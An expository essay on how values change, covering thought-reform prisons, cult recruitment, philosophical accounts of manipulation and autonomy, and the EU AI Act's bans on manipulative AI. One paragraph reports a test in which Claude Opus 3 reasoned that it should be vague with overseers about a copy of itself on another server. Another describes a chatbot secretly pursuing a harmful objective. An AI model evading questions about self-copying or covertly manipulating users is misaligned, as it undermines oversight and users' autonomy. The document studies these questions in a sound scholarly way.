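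Researchers can also test people when they think the experiment is over. Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, gave 17 highly responsive people the suggestion that for two days they would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment." The main test came as they were leaving, when a secretary in the waiting room used the word. Rokeach's letters from the NAACP served the same purpose for values. Rosenberg's participants argued for their new views over two weeks. A petition about housing, brought by someone with no visible link to the laboratory, would have shown whether they would also sign their names to those views.

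## Changing values by controlling a person's surroundings

Prison authorities can keep a man for years among people who all hold the views they want him to adopt, whereas participants in a hypnosis experiment go home to family and friends who have no stake in the suggestion. The Chinese Communists used prisons this way after winning the civil war in 1949, as part of a program called *thought reform*, which they also ran in universities, offices and villages. In 1951, the American journalist Edward Hunter translated a Chinese expression for it as "brainwashing."

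Two American researchers wrote the most detailed accounts of what happened to foreigners. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners in Hong Kong after their release from Chinese prisons, and reported on them in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). The psychologist Edgar Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960) reviews the treatment of civilians in China and prisoners of war in Korea.

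### What happened in the prisons

The police usually did not tell a prisoner what he had done. They treated his guilt as obvious to everyone but him, and expected him to work out his crime and confess to it. He got too little food and sleep. Guards made him stand or squat for hours, and if he seemed not to be trying, they chained his ankles and fastened his hands behind his back. He could not send or receive letters.

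A prisoner usually shared a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform but couldn't advance until he did. These cellmates insulted and sometimes beat him, and if he was handcuffed, he depended on them to feed him. According to Schein, they kept up the pressure around the clock for weeks or months.

Lifton divides the process into twelve steps, beginning with an assault on the prisoner's identity. Interrogators told a doctor he wasn't really a doctor and a priest he wasn't really a priest. They made prisoners denounce their friends, which left them feeling guilty and more dependent on their captors. Some prisoners hallucinated or thought about killing themselves. Then the officials suddenly became kind. In a sunlit room on Christmas Day, smiling judges offered one priest tea and cigarettes, said his treatment had been too harsh, and asked him for a really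 good confession. Lifton thinks that after such relief, prisoners began to want to help the officials reform them.

Invented crimes didn't satisfy the officials for long. A prisoner had to learn to see his real actions from "the people's standpoint." He might confess, for example, that his letters about a trip through farming country had given economic information to the American enemy.

Instructors also used the prisoners' own values to make them dissatisfied with themselves. One priest had a servant who made his bed at the mission. An instructor asked him whether he believed in serving others, and then who had made his bed. Rokeach's experiments also used this method on students, but they could go home after one session and were not punished if they were satisfied with their rankings.

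### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, explain the process with a model by the psychologist Kurt Lewin. They assume that many forces hold a person's beliefs and values in balance, such as his picture of himself and the opinions of people he cares about. Changing him takes three stages:

- *Unfreezing* upsets this balance, so that he feels a need to change.
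- *Changing* gives him something to move toward, such as new information, an argument or a person to imitate.
- *Refreezing* fits the new view into the rest of his personality and his relationships, with other people's support.

In the prisons, exhaustion, isolation and humiliation produced the unfreezing. The changing tended to begin when a prisoner realized that his cellmates sincerely wanted to reform themselves. He felt guilty for hating them, grew close to one or two, and tried to see himself as they did. Kelman would have called this identification. Until then, lectures and study sessions had little effect on Western prisoners. Once a prisoner accepted his guilt, his cellmates became friendly and his loneliness ended.

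The authorities had little control over refreezing, because they expelled most Western prisoners from China on release. The model can explain almost any outcome afterward, since a man who drops his new views can be described as never refrozen. But it implies that a former prisoner's new views should fade when he lives among people who don't share them, and researchers could check that.

### What the prisoners believed afterward

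Almost everyone made some sort of confession, according to Schein and colleagues, but far fewer changed their minds. Some took back their confessions as soon as they left China. Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full procedure, mostly in Beijing, because many prisons were inefficient or didn't bother.

Fifteen of Lifton's 25 Westerners were openly confused about their beliefs when he first met them. The others seemed to have either converted or resisted. When he followed up three or four years later, he counted only one real convert among the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon. He had heard of one or two more among scores of other prisoners. Most of the 25 now judged Communism more harshly than before their arrest. They still struggled with fear and guilt, though many said the experience had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people.

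Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 people chosen for having experienced the full force of the program, so the results don't show how common each outcome was. Some former prisoners praised their captors in stock phrases when they were released, but concluded within a year that they had acted under pressure. A very few kept much of what they had learned. They cared less about money and success and more about the poor, and some felt guilty about buying a few prints or even thinking of buying a house. They also dropped old friends who now struck them as selfish.

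These few people come closer to a change of values than anyone in the hypnosis experiments. The change affected many parts of their lives and lasted for years, and they approved of it. But none of them had transferred their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. They had also probably thought well of unselfishness before, since Schein points out that hardly anyone could object to the ideals the Communists professed. They changed in how much they were willing to give up for it. Some had come to China unsure of what they valued, which may have made them easier to influence. Years in prison could also change a person's priorities without any reform program. To separate the effects of prison from those of the program, we would need to compare these people with similar prisoners whom nobody had tried to reform.

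The results were mixed among the Chinese population too. Nearly everyone attended study groups of 10 to 12 people, where a member could raise doubts but the others had to argue for the official view. Visitors were struck by how alike people looked and spoke. Yet when Mao Zedong invited criticism in his Hundred Flowers speech, a burst of it followed, which Schein takes as a sign that for many people the reform was superficial.

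### Prisoners of war in Korea

Chinese forces used a milder version of thought reform on several thousand United Nations soldiers captured in the Korean War. More than 40 percent of the prisoners died in their first six months of captivity, mostly from lack of food, shelter and medical care. In the permanent camps, the Chinese separated officers from their men, planted informers and held back most letters except those with bad news. They gave food and cigarettes to prisoners who cooperated. They also held essay contests with food as the prize, and the most pro-Communist essay always won.

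Estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated range from 10 to 70 percent, depending on what counts as collaboration. Signing a peace petition, for example, is a much smaller concession than confessing to germ warfare. Global Dashboard quotes Schein as saying that most men collaborated at some point by doing things that seemed trivial to them but the Chinese could exploit. He thinks most were trying to survive and "virtually none" converted to Communism.

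When the Korean War ended, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner refused to go home. Two more Americans had refused at first but changed their minds, and the army court-martialed both. Fear of punishment may therefore have kept some of the 21 away, though most eventually returned to the United States.

Festinger's experiment suggests one reason why prisoners collaborated so much but converted so rarely. A hungry prisoner who praises Communism for extra food has at least as good an excuse as a student who gets twenty dollars for a lie, so he doesn't need to persuade himself that he meant it. Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions*, describes eight kinds of pressure that interrogators used on captured American airmen, all meant to produce compliance. In WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*, he says that "no one complied completely; no one resisted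 completely," and that how far a man complied probably had less to do with his moral character than with his situation.

### Joining the Unification Church

In the 1970s, parents and former members began to accuse new religious movements of brainwashing. They often accused the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in South Korea and whose members became known as Moonies. Its recruits were free to leave, so its workshops are a better test of what controlling someone's surroundings can do without force.

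The British sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recalls that a member suggested she study the church because he was worried about a forthcoming conference paper that relied on the media and one disaffected former member. She began about two years later. British Religion in Numbers reports that her questionnaire samples from 1978 and 1979 included 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them.

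The Spectator's 1984 review of Barker's book describes how members never left their guests alone and showered them with compliments. In Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Yet only 10 percent of those who attended a two-day workshop joined for more than a week. Two years later, only 4 percent were full-time members, so about six in ten of those who joined had left or become less involved.

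Critics of the church found even 4 percent remarkable. They pointed out that only about 1 percent of the audience came forward at Billy Graham's revival meetings, and that those people then went back to their families and jobs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who give up a weekend for a workshop are probably more interested to begin with. But the critics are right that a group can grow quickly by converting a few people in a hundred. Barker's figures show only that most guests could resist, and the church may still have strongly influenced the few who joined.

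*Psychological induction into the large-group* reports psychological tests given to people at several points in a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71 percent left, and 9 percent eventually joined. Those who joined accepted the church's beliefs no more than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. This fits Schein's account, in which the people a person cares about help keep his values in place. It also suggests that the workshops weren't enough to make someone join if he had close friends and family to go back to.

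Both studies counted members and didn't test whether anyone's values had changed. Some recruits may have joined because the church offered a way to live by ideals they already had.

### Is coercive persuasion a scientific concept?

Schein and colleagues preferred the term *coercive persuasion* to "brainwashing." Psychologists and judges later argued over whether coercive persuasion could also occur in religious groups that don't imprison anyone. David Molko and Tracy Leal, two former members of the Unification Church, sued the church in California. They said its recruiters had denied belonging to the church and then used mind control on them.

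In the case, the American Psychological Association (APA) joined a brief that called the former members' theory of coercive persuasion "not a meaningful scientific concept." The brief argued that the theory expressed a negative value judgment about religion in scientific terms, and that making the church pay damages on that basis would violate its religious freedom. The APA later withdrew from the brief. Its own task force had defended the opposite view in Margaret Singer's *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion and Control*. Singer had studied returned prisoners of war with Schein in the 1950s, and thought some religious groups used related methods to control recruits.

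In a May 1987 memo, an American Psychological Association (1987) board rejected her report because it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" the organization required. The Italian scholar Massimo Introvigne later wrote that the APA had thereby officially declared brainwashing theories about religious movements unscientific. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* disputes that the memo settled the matter. The memo seems too narrow to support Introvigne's reading, since the board was judging one report and added that it didn't have enough information to take a position on the wider issue.

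The courts didn't settle it either. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California ruled 6 to 1 that the two former members could take their fraud claims to trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*, the majority reasoned that the state may restrict religious conduct, though not religious belief, and that the recruits hadn't knowingly consented to what followed. The dissenting judge argued, in the opinion also published as *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, that persuasion without physical force is lawful and that courts should not review religious conversions. In *US v. Fishman* (1990), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred Singer and another expert from testifying about thought reform in defense of a man who blamed Scientology's influence for his alleged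 fraud.

Part of the disagreement is that "coercive persuasion" can mean either a set of methods or their effect. Researchers can observe whether a group deceives its recruits, tires them out and keeps them away from outsiders. It is much harder to show that these methods overcame a particular recruit's will, and there is no agreed test for telling such a recruit from a willing convert. Singer's side can fairly point out that cellmates influenced prisoners' beliefs more than chains did, and that a religious group can also surround a person with believers. But the prisoners couldn't leave their cellmates, whereas about nine in ten of Barker's guests went home and did not return.

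Some sociologists think that control over people's surroundings does more to explain why members stay in such groups than why they join. Someone who has given up her job, savings and old friends has little to return to, and everyone she meets shares the group's priorities. It is hard to tell from membership figures whether these conditions maintain members' values, because people who stop believing are more likely to leave.

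The prisoners in China are better evidence on this point, because the timing of their release usually depended on diplomacy, not on what they believed by then. Several who defended their captors when they were released changed their minds after returning home. Others were still wavering years later, and Schein and colleagues expected them to settle on the values that their new friends supported.

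## What makes influence manipulative

If the Unification Church's recruiters lied about which group they belonged to, that is easy to condemn. Whether the compliment about Barker's nose was manipulative is less clear, and may depend on the speaker's intent, how the compliment worked or whether she saw through it.

"Influence that is neither force nor honest argument" is too broad a definition of manipulation, though people often use the word that way. Few people would accuse someone of manipulating an interviewer by dressing up for a job interview, even though one day's clothes do little to justify the impression she wants to make. Philosophers have looked for a narrower definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several rival accounts.

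### Five accounts of manipulation

Many writers think manipulation bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes a moviegoer want a Coke. But a parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a new phone has thought about the decision, probably at length. If the definition also covers any influence that isn't strictly rational, it counts wearing a suit to a job interview as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people accept much of what others tell them without deliberating, and nobody thinks all those speakers are manipulators. Some philosophers therefore say manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator needs his victim to reason, because he exploits her efforts to act on good reasons.

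In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defends a different account, on which a manipulator tries to give someone a *faulty mental state*, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is the classic case, since he gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and makes him jealous without cause. Emotional blackmail is a counterexample, because a man who warns his friend that he will sulk if she misses his party manipulates her by telling the truth. Noggle has since widened his account to include getting people to act against their own better judgment, but this may not cover the blackmail case, since going to the party could be a sensible way to deal with a friend who sulks.

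Noggle's account is also hard to apply to values, because people disagree about what makes a value faulty. A follower of Hume would say that a value is faulty only if it rests on a false belief. On that view, a recruiter who flatters someone for months until she cares more about tradition hasn't necessarily given her a faulty value, even if his method seems manipulative.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as *hidden influence* that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. This seems to fit the biased writing assistants in Williams-Ceci's experiments, since most people who used them denied that the assistants had any influence. But some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her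 that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can clearly see what he is doing.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim noticed it. Whether a car salesman manipulates a customer would then depend on how alert the customer is. Governments might conclude that they should teach the public to spot tricks instead of restricting the people who use them.

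Noticing manipulation seems to weaken it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. During the conversation, some participants saw labels that identified the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less toward the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no labels. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning about the tactics from that of learning about the incentives, and participants could easily guess that the researchers hoped they would resist. But since the chatbot used the same kind of tactics on both groups, it would be strange to say that it manipulated only the people who saw no labels.

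Other philosophers think of manipulation as *pressure* that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but she agrees in order to stay on good terms with him. The account also fits nagging and emotional blackmail. It doesn't fit Iago, who deceives Othello without pressuring him, so most of its defenders say only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

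Klenk argues that defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. This definition would also give little guidance to a chatbot designer, because a disclaimer might help against hidden influence but would do nothing about pressure.

Klenk argues that manipulation is *careless* influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they may have for doing so. For example, a fraudster who fakes a message from a child in distress doesn't particularly want to deceive the parents, and would use any other method that brought in the money. He may plan the fraud in great detail, but he is careless in Klenk's sense because he doesn't care whether the message shows the parents any reason to pay.

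This definition is broad. A father who distracts his toddler with a song to get her into her coat isn't trying to show her why she needs one. Klenk accepts that such parents manipulate their children, and suspects that it is often permissible. In a harder case from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters good arguments only because she thinks good arguments will win the election. Klenk considers her manipulative too, but the voters got reasons they could examine, so it is hard to see what they could complain about. Klenk (2024, *Rethinking Manipulation*) lists the risk of counting too much as manipulation among the problems still to solve.

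### A photograph, a compliment and a hypnotic suggestion

The accounts give different verdicts on three cases:

- A doctor shows a smoker a genuine, frightening photograph of a diseased lung. The smoker already knew that smoking causes cancer.
- A church member flatters a guest. The guest knows that members flatter everyone, but enjoys it and stays another day.
- A smoker asks a hypnotist to suggest that cigarettes will taste foul to her.

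| Manipulation is... | The photograph | The flattery | The hypnotic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only on a loose reading | Only on a loose reading | Yes, if hypnosis works as people imagine |
| Causing a faulty mental state | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | Yes, at least as an attempt | Probably not |
| Hidden influence | No | No | No |
| Pressure | No | Only if the guest would pay for leaving | No |
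| Careless influence | Depends on why the doctor chose it | Yes | Yes |

The photograph gives the smoker no new facts, but it may help her appreciate what she already knew. Her fear seems appropriate if the picture shows a common result of smoking. If the doctor chose a gruesome but very rare complication, the photograph would still be genuine, but it could make her more afraid than the risk justifies. On Klenk's account, a doctor could also manipulate her with a photograph of a common result, by choosing it only because it gets the most people to quit. The smoker couldn't tell from the photograph why the doctor chose it.

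The member's flattery of the guest counts most clearly against the hidden influence account, because people call a flatterer manipulative even when he fools nobody. Klenk points out that we can ask whether someone *acts* manipulatively without asking whether he succeeds in manipulating anyone. A defender of the account could use this distinction to say that the member tried to manipulate the guest but failed. But the flattery did get her to stay, so this reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

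Hypnosis is a standard example of bypassing reason, but the experiments by Orne and by Palfi and colleagues suggest that hypnotized people cooperate more than this implies. The smoker also thought about what she wanted before she asked for the suggestion. Klenk's definition seems wrong to count the suggestion as manipulation, which it does because the hypnotist picks a foul taste for its effect and doesn't try to show her why she should quit. If he gave the same suggestion to a client who had come for help with sleeping, that would clearly be manipulative. The only difference is that the client hadn't agreed to it, and none of the five definitions mentions consent. Klenk could say that consent makes manipulation permissible, though it seems more natural to say that the smoker was using the hypnotist to carry out her own decision.

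Such cases have led some philosophers to give up on an exact definition. Shlomo Cohen thinks influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as exploiting weaknesses, being hard to see through and having effects the target doesn't want. That matches how people use the word, but it leaves borderline cases undecided, so it isn't precise enough for a law.

### Manipulation without intention

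Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats Noggle's account as the leading example of those that define manipulation by what the influencer intends. This definition causes difficulties even among humans. Kate Manne, for example, describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and that seems to be their purpose, but she doesn't consciously intend it.

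Software makes the problem worse. Suppose the owner of a website uses a program that tests versions of a page and keeps whichever one retains the most subscribers. That version may make cancelling so tiring that people give up. If a designer had done this on purpose, we would call it manipulation. But the owner wanted only an effective page, and the program had no understanding of its effect on people.

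It is less clear that modern chatbots lack intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3, a model made by Anthropic, to defend its goal at all costs, then asked it how a copy of it had ended up on another server. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that it would be best to be vague and redirect their attention. Some philosophers would disagree about whether that was an intention or an imitation of one. An account of manipulation that depends on intention can't classify the model's answer until they settle this.

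Accounts based on bypassing reason, hidden influence or pressure are easier to apply without knowing anyone's intentions, because an observer can look at how the influence works. Noggle's account could also be applied this way if it counted any influence that causes mistakes as manipulation, but then an honest doctor who repeats a textbook error would be a manipulator.

Klenk's account of manipulation uses function in place of intention. A video site's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designers intended. If it shows someone an extremist video because such videos hold people's attention, the choice doesn't depend on whether she has any reason to watch it. On this account, the system works manipulatively even though it has no attitude toward reasons.

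On Klenk's account, whether a chatbot is manipulative depends partly on how it was trained. Two chatbots could give a user the same advice, one because its developers rewarded accurate explanations and the other because its developers rewarded whatever kept users talking. Only the second would be manipulative. Klenk thinks that no one can reliably detect manipulation from the words alone, since "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. This is a problem for researchers who count manipulative phrases in chatbots' answers. Klenk's account also has a problem, because developers usually reward several things at once, and it may be impossible to tell which of them explains a particular answer.

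People with good intentions can still use bad methods of influence. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, gives the example of a system built to promote healthier behavior, which may bypass its users' reasoning or act without their consent.

Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding, which is close to the hidden influence account. But they call the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice, and say that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. They don't try to settle these disputes, so their review includes experiments on persuasion that some people would consider harmless or even good, such as one in which a chatbot argued people out of conspiracy theories.

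### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2, 2025. Companies that violate it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a system only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
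- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior substantially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same requirement of significant harm.

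The Act doesn't define "manipulative," but its preamble gives some indication of what lawmakers meant. It covers techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so the influence doesn't have to be hidden. It also doesn't require that a company intended significant harm. Psychological treatment is allowed if it follows the law and medical standards, for instance with the patient's explicit consent. This would probably allow an AI system to give a smoker a hypnotic suggestion she had asked for as part of such treatment.

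The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025, and courts may interpret the Act differently. According to the guidelines, persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. The doctor's photograph would count as persuasion by this standard. The guidelines also say that the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques during training, even if nobody intended it to use them. This position is closer to Klenk's than to Noggle's.

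A separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, deals with the most powerful models before anyone has used them to cause harm. The Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four kinds of large-scale risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and *harmful manipulation*. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Signing is voluntary, but the Act itself has required developers of these models to assess and reduce such risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026.

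### A change of values that does no measurable harm

Suppose a companion chatbot uses emotional tactics that its user can't resist, and over several months she comes to care more about obedience and less about independence. She turns down a job abroad because her parents want her to stay. She is healthy, content and no poorer than before. The chatbot has impaired her judgment, and she has made a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. But Article 5 would probably not apply, because it is hard to identify any significant harm.

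One of the Commission's examples supports this reading. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, which causes them some discomfort and stress. The guidelines say that this isn't significant harm, since the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Act also requires, separately from harm, that the system impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The harm requirement would add very little if that impairment also counted as the harm. This weakens the argument, which a lawyer for the woman who stayed home could make, that losing control over her own values is a harm in itself.

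Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. Surgeons can influence patients by telling them that 90 percent of people survive an operation rather than that 10 percent die. People still argue over whether this is manipulative and wrong even if the patient benefits from the operation. Many philosophers think that manipulation is wrong because it undermines people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. Sarah Buss disagrees, pointing out that manipulated people still make their own choices. Claudia Mills thinks manipulation is wrong because it treats a person's reasons as "causal levers" to pull. On her view, it would make no difference that the woman is content.

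Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, draw a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* between harm in the process and harm in the outcome. They think manipulation always causes harm in the process, whether or not it succeeds, because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate. They point out that the AI Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

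The code goes further than Article 5 in one way, by covering distorted beliefs as well as behavior. It doesn't mention values, but if a model could shift the priorities of millions of users, a company that signed the code would have good reason to treat that as a risk. The code would do little for a single person whose values were changed by a chatbot.

To judge whether the chatbot had harmed her, a court would also have to choose between her old values and her new ones. Giving up the job was a serious loss by her old values but the right thing to do by her new ones, so if the court asked her, she would say she had no complaint.

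## When a change of values is a person's own

The woman who gave up a job abroad after months with a companion chatbot would say she is happy with her new values, though before she started using it she would probably have hated the idea of them. Proving that the chatbot manipulated her wouldn't settle whether the values are now hers. Parents sometimes trick a reluctant child into taking piano lessons, and the child may grow up to love music as genuinely as anyone. A brain tumor can make a cautious man reckless without anyone manipulating him, and his family would be unlikely to say he has come to value risk.

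The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) treats whether a change of values is a person's own as a question about autonomy, as distinct from freedom. Roughly, a person is free if she can act on her desires, and autonomous if those desires are her own. Other writers ask whether the change is *legitimate*, meaning that it came about in an acceptable way, whatever we think of the result. For example, an atheist can accept that a monk came to his faith legitimately.

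Philosophers have proposed several tests, and three imaginary people help to compare them. A student takes a class on the treatment of animals and, after a term of arguments, cares far more about animal suffering. A man who lives for his career asks a hypnotherapist to help him care less about promotion and more about his children. A recruit joins a religious group on a remote farm, hears from nobody outside for six months, and comes to value obedience above independence. Suppose all three changes are real and lasting, although experiments on hypnosis have not produced anything like the second.

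### Approval before and after

Requiring that each person would have approved of the change beforehand seems too strict. The patient passes this test, since the change was his idea, and the recruit almost certainly fails. But the student may fail too, because before the class she thought that people who worried about chickens were sentimental. She might have picked another course if she had known how this one would change her. Many adults have priorities that would have dismayed them at sixteen, so under this test much of ordinary growing up would count as illegitimate.

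Prior approval can also cover less than it seems to. The patient asked to care less about promotion, but he may not have foreseen that he would lose interest in the colleagues who were his closest friends.

If we ask afterwards instead, all three say yes, including the recruit. She has learned to value obedience, and an obedient member approves of what her leaders have taught her. Her approval comes from the same influence as the value, so it can't show that the influence was acceptable. This is a standard objection to accounts like Frankfurt's, which rely on a person's desires about her desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that manipulation or oppression can taint someone's reflective judgments as much as her everyday choices. If we need a further judgment to support the first, that judgment may be tainted too, and so on without end.

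In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) points out a similar circle that arises even without outside influence. A person who asks whether one of her values is worth having judges partly by that value, because she still has it. She could instead ask whether someone with only her other values would adopt it, but the answer would be about that imaginary person, not about her.

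Later approval is still some evidence that a change of values is a person's own. If the recruit disliked her own obedience after six months of pressure to embrace it, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't hers. Her approval would also be stronger evidence if it lasted among people who disagreed with her. A few of the former prisoners in China whom Schein and colleagues interviewed still cared less about money and more about the poor after going home, where nobody rewarded them for it.

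### How the value came about

Some philosophers look at how a person came to hold a value. In 1991, John Christman proposed, roughly, that a value is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. He also required that nothing had disabled her ability to reflect on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of condition as ruling out approval given in circumstances that effectively prevent reflection. The recruit's acceptance wouldn't count, for example, if the group had kept her too exhausted to think.

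Alfred Mele used a story about two philosophers to argue that whether a person's values are her own depends partly on her history. A dean admires Ann's dedication to her work and secretly has brainwashers give the same values to Beth, a talented colleague with many other interests. Beth wakes up as devoted as Ann and, like Ann, fully approves of her values on reflection. If only Ann's values are her own, the difference must lie in the past. Mele thinks Beth's values are not her own because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life. He makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, which would cover the hypnotherapy patient.

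If the test is whether someone would accept the history of her new values once she knew it, the changed person is still the judge, which is the same weakness that later approval has. If Beth learned what the dean did, she might thank him. The recruit might say that God used her isolation to reach her. The test can also be too strict. A woman who discovers that she took up chess only to impress a boy may be too embarrassed to accept that history, but after twenty years the love of chess is surely hers.

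Mele's condition doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her history, so it avoids this problem. But it requires distinguishing influences that bypass a person's control from those that work through it. That is hardest for childhood, when parents pass on values before the child has much control to bypass. If such values can become a person's own later, then values an adult acquired through influences that bypassed her control might too.

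### Whether the change answered to reasons

Other philosophers, including Bernard Berofsky, connect autonomy with the ability to respond to reasons. On this view, the student's change is the most autonomous, because she changed in response to arguments and presumably would have changed less if they had been worse. The patient's change hardly counts as autonomous if we consider only the hypnotic suggestion, which gave him no reason to love his children more, but it seems more autonomous if we include his decision to ask for the suggestion.

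Hardly anyone comes to love a friend or a hometown because of an argument. Critics complain that accounts that tie autonomy to reasoning present the autonomous person as a cold calculator. A defender can reply that a person's feelings should at least be open to correction, so that she would care less about a friend who turned out to be cruel. That requirement is more plausible, but it mainly concerns how she holds a value now rather than how she got it.

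People can also present reasons selectively. The recruit responded sensibly to the reasons she had, but her leaders may have told her, truthfully, that many people with successful careers are lonely, and never let her talk to anyone who had left the group and was happier.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to distinguish a person who has reconsidered what matters from one who has drifted under pressure. They suggest that a new value might count as an improvement, from the person's own point of view, if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for instance, might come to see both as parts of respecting the other person, and so learn when each should come first. The student can name an omission, since she had never considered what animals feel. But so can the recruit, who had overlooked how lonely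 her independence made her. To tell them apart, we would still have to find out whether each could have discovered that she was wrong.

### Changes that no earlier value can justify

All these tests become harder to apply when someone can't understand a value until she has it. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, asks readers to imagine that Dracula offers to make them vampires. Friends who have accepted love their new life, but say that only a vampire can understand its value. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and changes what she cares about. Having a child, emigrating or joining the military can do both. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't compare how life would feel with and without one, because she doesn't yet know what being a parent is like. She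 also can't rely on her present values, because becoming a parent may change them.

The vampires' recommendations don't help much. Paul suggests that Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires, in which case their enthusiasm is just an effect of the bite. She thinks parenthood also changes some people so that they welcome what they hadn't expected. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) disagrees with her mainly about how far evidence from other people should guide such decisions. Surveys of parents do seem useful for finding out how many regret having children. Regret is more informative than satisfaction here because it comes from people who became parents without coming to welcome it.

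According to a review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, her preferred solution is to choose an experience in order to discover what it is like, whether good or bad. That may make the decision rational, but it doesn't make every change that follows legitimate. The recruit might have gone to the farm out of this curiosity, but that wouldn't excuse the leaders for cutting her off from her family.

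Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values a person already has, she is only working out the consequences of who she was. If it doesn't follow from them, it came to her by accident or from outside, and she didn't bring it about. Either way, it seems nobody can give herself a truly new value.

Callard argues that people can acquire new values through *aspiration*. A student may suspect that there is something in classical music she can't yet hear. She takes a class, makes herself sit through symphonies, perhaps with the promise of chocolate, and gradually learns to listen as people who love music do. She can't say exactly what she is after until she has it. In Callard's view, the earlier self tries to live up to a later self whose values she only partly understands, rather than deciding what those values should be. The later values are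 the standard for judging her efforts.

This can't mean that a change is a person's own whenever her later self approves of how it came about, or the recruit's change would count too. But Callard's remarks about teachers suggest a difference between aspirants and the recruit. Aspirants depend heavily on other people at first and then less and less, like a child learning to ride a bike, while the recruit depends on her leaders more every month.

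Callard contrasts aspiration with medical help, where a patient knows that he wants a cure and can leave the method to the doctor. The hypnotherapy patient is closer to the medical patient than to an aspirant, because he already thought that his children mattered more than a promotion and wanted his feelings to match that judgment. If this is right, he approved of the change because it served a value he already had, and his values changed less than it first appeared.

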